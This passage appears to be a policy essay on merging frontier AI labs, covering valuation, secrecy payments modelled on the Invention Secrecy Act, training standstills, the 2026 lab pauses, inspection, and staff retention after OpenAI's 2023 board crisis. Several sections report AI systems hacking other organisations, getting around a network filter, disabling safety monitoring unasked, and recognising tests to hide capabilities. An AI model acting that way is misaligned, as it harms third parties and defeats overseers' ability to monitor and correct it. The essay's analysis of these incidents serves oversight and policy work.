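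### A lab that doubles within months

The shipbuilders took three years to become worth more than the price set for them, but a lab can do so far sooner. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026. If a lab's value doubled every six months and the transfer came three years after the valuation date, its owners would receive one sixty-fourth of what the lab was worth at the transfer.

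Britain could use an old price because owners could not refuse it. The court said the state was "proceeding by compulsion and not by inducement". A sponsor who needs the labs' agreement has to make joining at least as good for each lab as staying out (the participation condition). Whether an early valuation date allows this depends on when the labs have to decide.

The market price on the valuation date already includes the growth that investors expect. Suppose three labs are each worth 100, and each has a one-third chance of doubling to 200 within six months and a two-thirds chance of falling to 50. The average outcome is 100, so a guaranteed 100 is a fair offer on the valuation date, and cautious owners might prefer it to the gamble. If the owners can wait six months before deciding, one lab will typically be worth 200, and its owners will refuse. The other two will be worth 50 each, and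 their owners will accept 100. The sponsor then pays 200 for two labs worth 100 together, and the strongest lab stays outside.

Only an extreme threat could bring the leader back. If the leader thought the government had a 50% chance of carrying it out, the threatened measures would have to cost the lab 200, its entire value, to reduce its outside option to 100. Fixing the date and collecting binding signatures at almost the same time would be better. Even then, a lab with an excellent unreleased model knows it is worth more than investors think and will be the least willing to sign.

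A six-month average share price, like the one Britain used, would also not be available immediately. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, so it will not have six months of public prices until about May 2027. Google DeepMind has no share price of its own. In 1977 the state valued some subsidiaries from their parent's share price, but only when the subsidiary made up a substantial part of the group. It valued BAC from its earnings instead, and a lab that loses money has no earnings to base a valuation on.

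British law on the compulsory purchase of land offers a compromise by paying owners the value on the day the authority takes possession, but nothing for works carried out after the formal notice. A similar rule for labs would pay owners for staff, customers and existing models at transfer-day prices, but not for any model trained after the announcement. Owners would benefit from growing demand but not from racing. It is unclear how a valuer could separate gains from demand and gains from racing. Existing models also lose value quickly, so a long delay before the transfer might still leave owners with much less than they expected.

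Paying in shares of the merged entity solves more of the problem than paying in government bonds, because the early valuation date then decides only how the labs divide the entity. Suppose three labs are each worth 100 and each receives a third. If all of them double in value, each third is worth 200, and no owner loses from the early date. But shares protect less against racing than bonds do. A training run that costs 30 and adds 80 would earn a lab's owners about 17, a third of the net gain, compared with nothing under fixed-price bonds and 50 if they were paid market value on the transfer day. Shares also do not help with a lab that has pulled far ahead of the others. If one lab doubles while the other two halve, each third is worth 100 while the leader's own lab is worth 200, so the leader would still rather stay out.

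## The Invention Secrecy Act: paying inventors not to publish

The British rules could undo a sale or recover a dividend, but they had no remedy against an owner who made a secret public. The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what they have described in a patent application, and it gives them a right to compensation. Paying labs to keep their weights private would work on the same principle. The Act's record is discouraging, because inventors have struggled to collect the compensation.

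### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out the exception. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks publishing an application might harm national security, he shows it to the defence agencies, such as the Defense Department and the Department of Energy. If one of them concludes that publication would do harm, the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

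Under a secrecy order, the inventor may not disclose the invention, or any material information about it, without permission. Examiners assess the application until it is ready for approval, then stop. The inventor can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. Code, an order lasts at most a year, but the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency that asked for it finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. In a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without renewal until six months to a year after it ends.

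The USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order, some stricter than others. The mildest controls disclosures that would be unlawful exports and otherwise permits the widest use of the information. Another treats the application like any other classified material, and a general order covers the remaining cases.

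Under a separate rule, nobody may apply for a foreign patent on any invention made in the United States until six months after applying there, unless they have a licence. This gives the agencies time to review the invention before its details go abroad.

### What the inventor stands to lose

The inventor can ask the agency for compensation for the damage the secrecy order causes and for the government's use of the invention. If they can't agree, the U.S. Code lets the agency pay at most 75% of the sum it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention. Anyone who wilfully discloses the invention also faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

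These rules fit the incentive condition with penalties, q(B + P) ≥ G. B is the patent and the compensation claim, which the inventor forfeits by disclosing, and P is the fine and the prison term. The chance of detection, q, is close to 1 if the inventor publishes openly and much lower if the inventor quietly sells the details to a foreign buyer.

Even full compensation for damage gives inventors very little incentive to comply. Suppose an inventor could earn 30 by marketing the invention freely. The order then causes damage of 30, and full compensation equals the gain from breaking it. Before any penalty, an inventor who is certain of detection does equally well either way. If the agency pays only 75%, B falls to 22.5 and the penalty must be worth at least 7.5. If the inventor sees only one chance in ten of collecting the 30, B is worth 3 and the penalty must be worth 27. If the government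 would also detect a secret sale only half the time, the penalty must be worth 57.

The Act treats careless and deliberate disclosure differently, which would help with leaks from a lab. An inventor can forfeit the patent and the claim to compensation if anyone "in privity" with them (a close legal connection) discloses the invention, and the text does not require the disclosure to be deliberate. Only people who knew of the order and disclosed wilfully can be imprisoned. If a merger agreement copied this, a lab would lose its payment whenever its own people leaked the weights, so it could not keep the money by calling a deliberate release an employee's mistake, though it could still blame an outside thief.

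The participation condition doesn't apply to inventors who have already filed, because the order is compulsory. Inventors can avoid an order by keeping their work a trade secret and never applying for a patent. Labs already protect their weights this way, so the Act as it stands would not cover them, and a sponsor would need a new law or a contract.

### Collecting the money

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript, gives an unofficial total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

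The Patent Office lifted only 81 orders in the five years to 2024, about 16 a year, so agencies evidently renew almost all orders. Renewal costs an agency nothing unless the inventor later wins compensation, so it has little reason to let an order lapse. The Patent Office expects about 20 petitions a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and about five to lift one.

The official table leaves out compensation claims and payments. Most inventors may have little reason to claim compensation. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most orders cover inventions developed with government support, and a defence contractor may care more about its next contract than about damages. Only 76 of the 674 orders issued between 2020 and 2024 applied to private inventors, who probably depend most on the Act's compensation.

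*Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized* describes a case in which the government resisted a claim. Farrand Optical sued in 1955 over gun sights that another manufacturer had made for the Air Force. It won more than $650,000, but an appeals court reversed the judgment in 1962, seven years after the suit began, because Farrand had sued in the wrong court.

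In *Constant v. United States*, the secrecy order lasted only 15 months, until August 1971. The inventor sued in 1978, and the government argued that there was no claim because the order had not delayed the patent. In 1980 the court let the suit proceed because the order had interfered with efforts to finance and market the invention. Judge Davis called the wording of the compensation section "somewhat baffling".

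Large companies have waited even longer. In 1985 a Honeywell inventor applied for a patent on night-vision goggles that work with full-colour displays, and the Navy asked for a secrecy order. Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government* reports that the government lifted the order in 2000, and that the Court of Federal Claims later found the inventor had no standing to seek compensation. An appeals court disagreed 25 years after the application, according to *Honeywell Has Standing Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010), a summary by the law firm Finnegan. The appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the government had used the invention because of the application.

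Inventors must also prove their loss. In *Linick v. USA*, Wheeler (2012) lists proof of actual damage, and proof that the order caused it, among the issues. According to the Court of Federal Claims in *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), an inventor named Weiss lost because he had no evidence that any customer had ever wanted to license his invention. An order makes such evidence hard to gather, since the inventor needs permission to describe the invention to customers. Weiss also alleged, in *Weiss v. United States*, that the Air Force would let him seek foreign patents only if he first gave up any future claim for damages.

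These are the disputes that reached a judge, and agencies may have settled other claims quickly and fairly. But an inventor deciding whether to trust the promise can see only the court cases.

The patent may also be worth little by the time a secrecy order ends. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Patent Office, when asked, had no record of a patent on any invention released from secrecy in 2018.

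### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

The largest test of the policy came before the 1951 Act. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office keep inventions secret for as long as national defence required. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in every 25 applications. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer their inventions to the government in return for what Gross calls "a soft promise of eventual remuneration". The office lifted some orders early, mostly in 1945, and nearly all the rest on 30 November 1945.

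Gross traced 8,475 of the secret applications in wartime archives. He then compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. A firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than a firm with hardly any secret applications. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

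Most of the effect came from firms without a contract in the government's wartime research programme, where the gap was about 40 points in 1946–1950. Gross found no significant drop among the contractors. Small firms reacted far more strongly than large ones. Patent records can't rule out that some firms kept inventing but stopped patenting. Gross thinks a cut in research is more likely, because a switch to trade secrets should have shown up most among large firms.

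To measure commercial use, Gross searched five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. One company's catalogues are weak evidence, although the pattern is consistent with the orders' restrictions.

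Secrecy also slowed other inventors. Because the office lifted most orders at about the same time, a patent filed in 1940 had typically stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only months. Gross compared each group with other patents of the same type and year. He also examined 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed but left public, to check that the review itself did not cause any difference. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than prevented it. Citation records begin only in 1947, so they miss any earlier work that built on these patents.

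The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. Gross tracked new technical words from secret patents, such as "radar", in books and in other patents. Use of these words jumped in 1945, when the orders ended, and stayed higher. Since inventors had only a vague prospect of payment, something else must have kept most of them quiet. Fear of prison, patriotism, other wartime security rules and the hope of government contracts are all plausible reasons, and Gross's data cannot separate their effects.

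### Applying the model to weights

A payment modelled on the Act would be too small for a lab, as well as slow to arrive. The Act compensates damage, and a lab that sells access to a private model loses almost nothing when ordered not to publish it. The lab would therefore have no claim to compensation that it could forfeit by publishing. A trailing lab might gain by publishing its weights to wreck a merger, but a court is unlikely to count losing that opportunity as damage.

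The sponsor would do better to fix the sum in advance and give the money to an independent trustee. The trustee would pay the lab for each year its weights stayed private, without asking for proof of loss. At 10 a year for six years, a lab would stand to lose 60 by publishing at the start and 30 by publishing after three years. The gain from publishing a model probably also falls as it ages, but each new model would need its own payments. Yearly payments would also give the sponsor a reason to end the secrecy once it no longer served a purpose, whereas agencies have no such reason under the present Act.

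If labs doubt that they will be paid, the penalty has to deter them from publishing. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so deterrence would depend on the threat of prison for executives who authorise a release. Labs may also challenge a compulsory ban in court. The Federation of American Scientists calls secrecy orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain speech in advance, and a ban on publishing weights could raise the same objection. A lab would probably have a weaker case against a contract it had signed for money.

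Secrecy also harms people who don't work at the lab, and paying the lab doesn't make up for that. Safety researchers outside the labs use published weights to examine a model's inner workings, retrain it and test how easily its safeguards come off. Customers who only buy access can't do most of this. Under the Act, only the applicant can claim compensation, so people who would have built on a secret invention get nothing. Gross's results concern patents rather than safety research, but a similar delay of three or four years would be very long in AI. A sponsor would want to slow some of the lost work, since the same weights also help people build more capable models.

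Controlled sharing might reduce this harm. During the war, research contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted people, especially military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations of their patents. Contractors had other advantages, such as a government customer, so this is only weak evidence that sharing helped. A sponsor could still let vetted outside researchers study a lab's weights on secure machines, and count this sharing as compliance when it pays the lab.

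Some labs would profit from a ban on publishing even without payment. Gross suggests that secrecy can help established firms by holding back their rivals, and a lab that sells access to a private model would face less competition if nobody could publish a comparable one. The sponsor would save money by paying only the labs that might otherwise publish, but this would give every lab a reason to threaten publication, much as Westinghouse gained from making itself harder to leave out of RCA. A standard payment based on model size would avoid this problem, though some labs would then collect money for doing what they had already planned.

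## Freezing training and weight publication: merger law and the pauses of 2026

A lab offered a payment to keep its weights private can still publish them if it would gain more by doing so, whereas a standstill forbids publication. A standstill can also start before any conditional payment exists, in the months when labs have the strongest reason to rush. No government has imposed one on AI labs, but merger lawyers write something similar into most large deals, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own work.

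### Drawing the lines

A standstill has to separate permitted training from forbidden training, and computing power is the easiest measure to use. A sponsor can estimate the size of a run in advance from the number of chips and how long the lab plans to use them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning together with the original run. Without that rule, a lab could split one large run into two smaller ones and start the second from the first run's weights.

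A fixed limit on computing power loosens over time, because labs keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. A limit on capability would avoid this, but capability is harder to measure. In *ModelTalk*, a podcast by Schneider, Lambert and Sun, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, so lower is better. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its pretraining perplexity had improved, and asked other labs to do the same. Perplexity captures progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, but misses much of what labs add afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

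Testers can examine the finished model, but models increasingly recognise tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. A model that can tell might hide what it can do. A sponsor could use both kinds of limit, capping computing power to restrict which runs may start and testing capabilities to stop a smaller run that goes further than expected.

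The rule on weights has to cover more than publication, because a lab could also sell a copy to a foreign partner or store one in a data centre beyond the sponsor's reach. A safer rule would list the machines that may hold the weights and forbid every other copy. Anthropic has started to do something similar for its own security by requiring its most sensitive training and other model use to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

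A lab barred from selling itself or its chips could still transfer its staff and models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid to license its models, while Inflection continued as a separate company. The standstill should therefore cover exclusive licences and the hiring of whole teams. It should probably leave individual researchers free to resign, because they have broken no terms and trapping them would turn the people the merger most needs against it.

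The standstill also needs an end date, or a government that cannot pass its merger bill could freeze an industry indefinitely. Merger agreements usually set a date after which either side can walk away. A lab that wants the merger to fail could simply delay until then, so the sponsor should be able to extend the period when a lab caused the delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A permanent ban would need no end date, but it would also remove most of what makes a share in a merged entity valuable.

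The end of a freeze is risky if the merger has collapsed, because labs keep receiving chips throughout it. If a lab's stock of chips doubles over a year, it can start a run twice as large on the day the freeze ends, and so can its rivals. The sponsor could reduce this burst by raising the cap on computing power in steps.

### Carrying on as usual

Companies often sign a merger agreement months before they complete the merger, because they need approval from regulators or shareholders. The seller promises to run its business in the ordinary way until the merger is complete. It usually also promises not to issue shares, sell major assets, borrow heavily or change its executives' pay without the buyer's consent. These promises, which lawyers call interim operating covenants, protect the buyer from receiving a company very different from the one it agreed to buy. The buyer can refuse to complete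 the deal if the seller breaks an important covenant.

A frontier lab's ordinary business is to train a larger model every few months, so if AI labs copied these covenants, the promise to carry on as usual would allow the next run and might even require it. It could also penalize a pause. In 2019 a South Korean investor agreed to buy 15 American luxury hotels for $5.8 billion. When the pandemic came, the seller closed two of them and cut services at the others. A Delaware court let the buyer withdraw in 2020, and the state's supreme court agreed the following year, because the seller had departed from its past practice without asking for consent, even though its measures may have been reasonable. A lab that paused training after an accident could likewise be in breach. The standstill should therefore name the forbidden activities and state that pausing for safety is never a breach.

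Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 shows how a government can impose such a freeze without a contract. The Act lets ministers review acquisitions that might harm national security, and block them or set conditions. Buyers must report many deals in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. During a review, ministers can issue an interim order against any action that would make a final decision harder to carry out, such as handing over technology. The order can also appoint someone to supervise the company. Breaching it carries up to five years in prison or, for a company, a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The order lapses when the review ends, so ministers cannot use it as permanent regulation.

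The Act covers acquisitions of valuable information as well as of companies, so an order could plausibly stop a merging lab from sending its weights abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain would have some say in a merger that included it. It is less clear that an interim order could stop a training run. Ministers could still block a merger after a lab had trained a new model, although the model may raise the price or the danger.

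An American sponsor would need a new law to issue similar orders against domestic labs, and the draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would not grant that power. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model and show an imminent risk of very large harm. A lab that speeds up to win a bigger share of a merged entity rarely poses a provable imminent danger. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei went further and proposed that regulators be able to stop training, internal use or release when a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities.

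### What rivals may agree among themselves

The labs might agree on a freeze without waiting for a law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead lists an agreed pause as a useful form of cooperation, along with joint safety testing and sharing accident reports. Labs would promise to stop development if a model crossed a danger threshold, which would give them time to investigate without losing ground to each other.

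American antitrust law makes this the riskiest item on his list. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their benefits. Labs that agree not to train new models are limiting their future output. They could argue that the pause makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because low bids led to dangerous buildings, and the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. A pause with a narrow safety trigger might fare better than the engineers' blanket ban, but a lab's lawyers could not guarantee that.

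In 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had acknowledged that such collaboration could benefit consumers. This left cautious labs with less official guidance. The same year, Anthropic asked the government to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead suggests that Congress could build on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, and that regulators could issue new guidance. However, the existing protections fit a standstill badly, because they exist to help companies do research together rather than agree to stop.

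Companies that sign a merger agreement remain competitors in law until the deal closes, and in a large merger the buyer must notify the government and wait before taking control. Breaking this rule is called gun-jumping. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations that the buyers had taken over parts of the seller's business early, including by stopping it from drilling new wells. If OpenAI agreed to buy a rival and told it to halt a training run before closing, it would be doing much the same thing.

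These limits apply to agreements between companies. A single lab can pause whenever it likes, and labs can jointly ask Congress for a mandatory freeze. If a law orders each lab to stop, none of them needs an agreement with a rival. Legislation is therefore the safest route for a sponsor, especially given that one department's encouragement did not protect RCA's partners from another department's lawsuit. That route looks closed for now. Infobae reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has ruled out proposing new legislation, and that the accord several companies signed at the White House in September has no means of enforcement.

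### The pauses of 2026

Labs stopped some of their own work at least four times in 2026:

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and its next model was very good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models close to release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
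| Anthropic, summer | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training had got around a network filter | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

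OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause and its trigger, although the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed government websites. In each case, the lab itself decided what to pause and when to resume.

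That freedom shows in how the pauses ended. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The September pause sounded much broader, covering nearly all work in which the most capable models act through software tools. Yet Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) describes Astra modifying an internal program on 6 October, about two weeks later, so the pause had either ended or had exceptions. thezvi reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

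Anthropic's November pause is the closest to what a standstill would require, because it delayed a large training run that had a planned date. In a post on X, reproduced by Common Dreams, Amodei said the company delayed the run to make the new model more secure and better aligned. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News adds that the company moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, to safety and similar work, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

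Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run starts. Anthropic had listed the delay among the risks to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. This is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But the prospectus doesn't show how much longer the security work would have taken if Anthropic had trained the model at the same time.

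It is also hard to measure how much a lab loses by pausing. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, from the Associated Press, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, and careful investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus, so the rise doesn't show that pausing did no harm. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. In October he wrote that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June had probably erased a large part of Anthropic's lead of several months. These estimates come from the company, which gains from appearing to make sacrifices.

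Anthropic is also testing a freeze on the use of models rather than their training. For 14 days after it finishes a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study each new model before labs use it to build the next one. If a lab produced a new generation every 120 days and could not start the next one without using the newest model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model.

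The labs promise little in advance in their written policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez. If two labs follow a rule like Anthropic's, neither pauses when they are level with each other, which is when the race between them is fiercest.

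The November delay shows that a lab can do more than its policy requires. It doesn't show that the lab would keep delaying if a rival took the lead, and a standstill has to hold in that situation. In July, 1,224 employees of the labs signed a letter that described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing all the frontier labs together. The letter is reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

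### Who loses from a freeze

A freeze most benefits whichever lab is ahead when it starts, which is partly luck because labs overtake each other within weeks. Suppose two labs take turns in the lead, and the sponsor plans to give two thirds of a merged entity worth 300 to the lab that is ahead at closing and one third to the other. Without a freeze, each lab has an even chance of being ahead and expects 150. If the freeze begins just after one lab has released a new model, that lab will get 200 and the other 100. The trailing lab expects 50 less than it would without a freeze, so it will oppose the freeze or rush to release its next model before it begins.

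If the sponsor settles the shares at half each before the freeze, the freeze won't affect what either lab will own. Settling them first also matters because the leader has little reason to bargain seriously over shares once a freeze protects its position. Setting the valuation date in the past, as Britain did in the 1970s, would work if the labs sign when the freeze begins.

Fixed shares don't settle who earns what during the freeze. The leading lab keeps selling the better product, and no rival can replace it. If this brings the leader 4 a month at the other lab's expense, a year-long freeze moves 48 from the other lab to the leader, almost a sixth of the merged entity's value. Some merger agreements contain a ticking fee, which raises the price for each month that closing is late. The leader could similarly pay the other lab 4 a month, which would also remove the leader's reason to drag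 out the negotiations.

The sponsor could instead set the limit at the level of the best existing model and let the trailing lab catch up. The trailing lab gives up less this way, but a second lab would then hold a model as dangerous as the leader's, with another set of weights to guard. The leader would also lose its advantage, so it would want compensation.

Amodei's waiting period has the opposite effect from a general freeze. It applies to models that greatly increase capability, so it mainly slows the leading lab while the others catch up. Tech Trenches argues that his proposals still favour the biggest companies, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can more easily afford government tests, resident evaluators and a long wait. Both effects could occur, in which case a well-funded lab just behind the leader would gain the most, and a small lab that had only just reached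 the frontier would suffer the most from the fixed costs.

### Who would check

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the closest thing to an existing inspector. It grew out of an essay that Hassabis published in July. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report, describes his plan for a body to test advanced models before release. The government would oversee it, the industry would fund it, and independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would staff it. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

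The plan has since moved away from government. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the heads of the three labs agreed on independent testing but not on Washington's role. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September they planned their own Standards Authority. The founders are still arguing over who should run the tests. Huxiu argues that if the Authority both writes the rules and runs the tests, outsiders may suspect it of favouring its founders, while any other testers will need money, computing power and access to unreleased models.

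Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly advised President Trump against such a body in a phone call last summer. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian lab Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This objection would be much stronger if the Authority supervised a freeze, because the same three labs would be enforcing an agreement to hold back output. Labs can decline to join the Authority, whereas American law requires nearly all stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, the Authority's model. A freeze that Meta or xAI could ignore would not last long.

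The Authority's most useful feature for a standstill is its support for evaluators who work inside the labs. In an early example, researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. An evaluator who can make that estimate could probably notice that a lab had restarted a very large training run.

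Full access for evaluators is harder to secure. Tech Trenches writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the labs have not kept their promise of employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. This problem would be smaller in a merger than in ordinary regulation, since the merged entity will eventually own the secrets. Until then, each lab would worry that an evaluator might pass its methods to a rival, so evaluators would have to report only to the sponsor. Anthropic has promised a proposal on the access and independence of embedded evaluators by 15 December.

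To verify a standstill, evaluators would need records of every large computing job, a complete list of the lab's data centres, and the right to ask staff what a job is for. Periodic visits would not be enough, because the two independent assessments a year in Anthropic's draft bill would leave gaps of about six months, long enough to finish a training run and destroy the evidence. The records must also be protected from tampering by the lab's own AI. OpenAI disclosed in October that its models had twice disabled safety monitoring while working on internal systems, apparently without anyone asking them to.

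Better inspection also makes the other terms cheaper. In the earlier illustration of a secret training run, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% cuts the payment the sponsor must put at risk from 60 to 37.5. Evaluators add little protection against weight publication, because everyone would notice it without them.

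## Paying researchers to stay: OpenAI in 2023 and Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s

A standstill can freeze a lab's chips and weights, but its researchers can still resign the day after the sponsor announces the merger. Owning shares in a company gives no right to its employees' future work, so the lab's owners can't promise their staff to the sponsor, and the staff need a separate offer.

A sponsor that took over a lab by force would get its code, data and chips, but not what the staff have never written down, such as which experiments are worth running or why a training run did worse than expected. jhallard thinks much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is of this kind and can't be seized. A merged entity would badly need this knowledge. Any lab can use another's chips, but an improvement designed for one model architecture may be hard to carry over to another without the people who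 understand it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, where courts refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses and have also refused to let employers cancel earned benefits because someone joined a competitor. The state does let people who sell their stake in a business promise the buyer not to compete. A sponsor buying out a lab could ask its founders for that promise, but a court might not enforce it against an engineer with a tiny holding. Congress could override California's rule, but a researcher barred from other labs could still retire, or stay and do as little as possible. In jhallard's thought experiment, the staff of a lab under compulsion stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork, and a job takes twice as long as usual even before anyone has resigned.

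### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors ran into this problem in November 2023. As the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, they had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. On Friday 17 November they dismissed Altman and gave little explanation. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that they doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury in that case sided with Altman.

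South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* describes the next three days. Microsoft (OpenAI's largest investor) and other backers spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former president, to run a new AI unit. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless every director resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised each of them a job. Salesforce, another software company, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

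By Tuesday at least 725 people had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and McCauley left the board.

A pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff a strong reason to want Altman back. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The sale was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet paid. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. She also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the employees' letter. Some investors considered writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero, apparently to press the directors to resign.

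Many who signed probably did not want to work at Microsoft. Employees saw it as bureaucratic and feared losing the share sale, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays Business Insider's reporting. Helen Toner, another of the directors, gives two more reasons for the signatures. In an interview summarised in *OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*, she said staff heard only two possibilities, Altman's return or the company's destruction. She also said employees had seen Altman retaliate against people and were afraid to oppose him, as Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports. Toner is a party to the dispute, but her account is compatible with the financial one. The 94% signing rate therefore overstates how many would have left.

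The directors could not know how many staff would leave, but they had reason to take the threat seriously. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has testified that the company made contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. No court or shareholder had overruled the directors. They most likely gave way because, if even half the staff had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company that struggled to build its next model while Altman's team worked at Microsoft.

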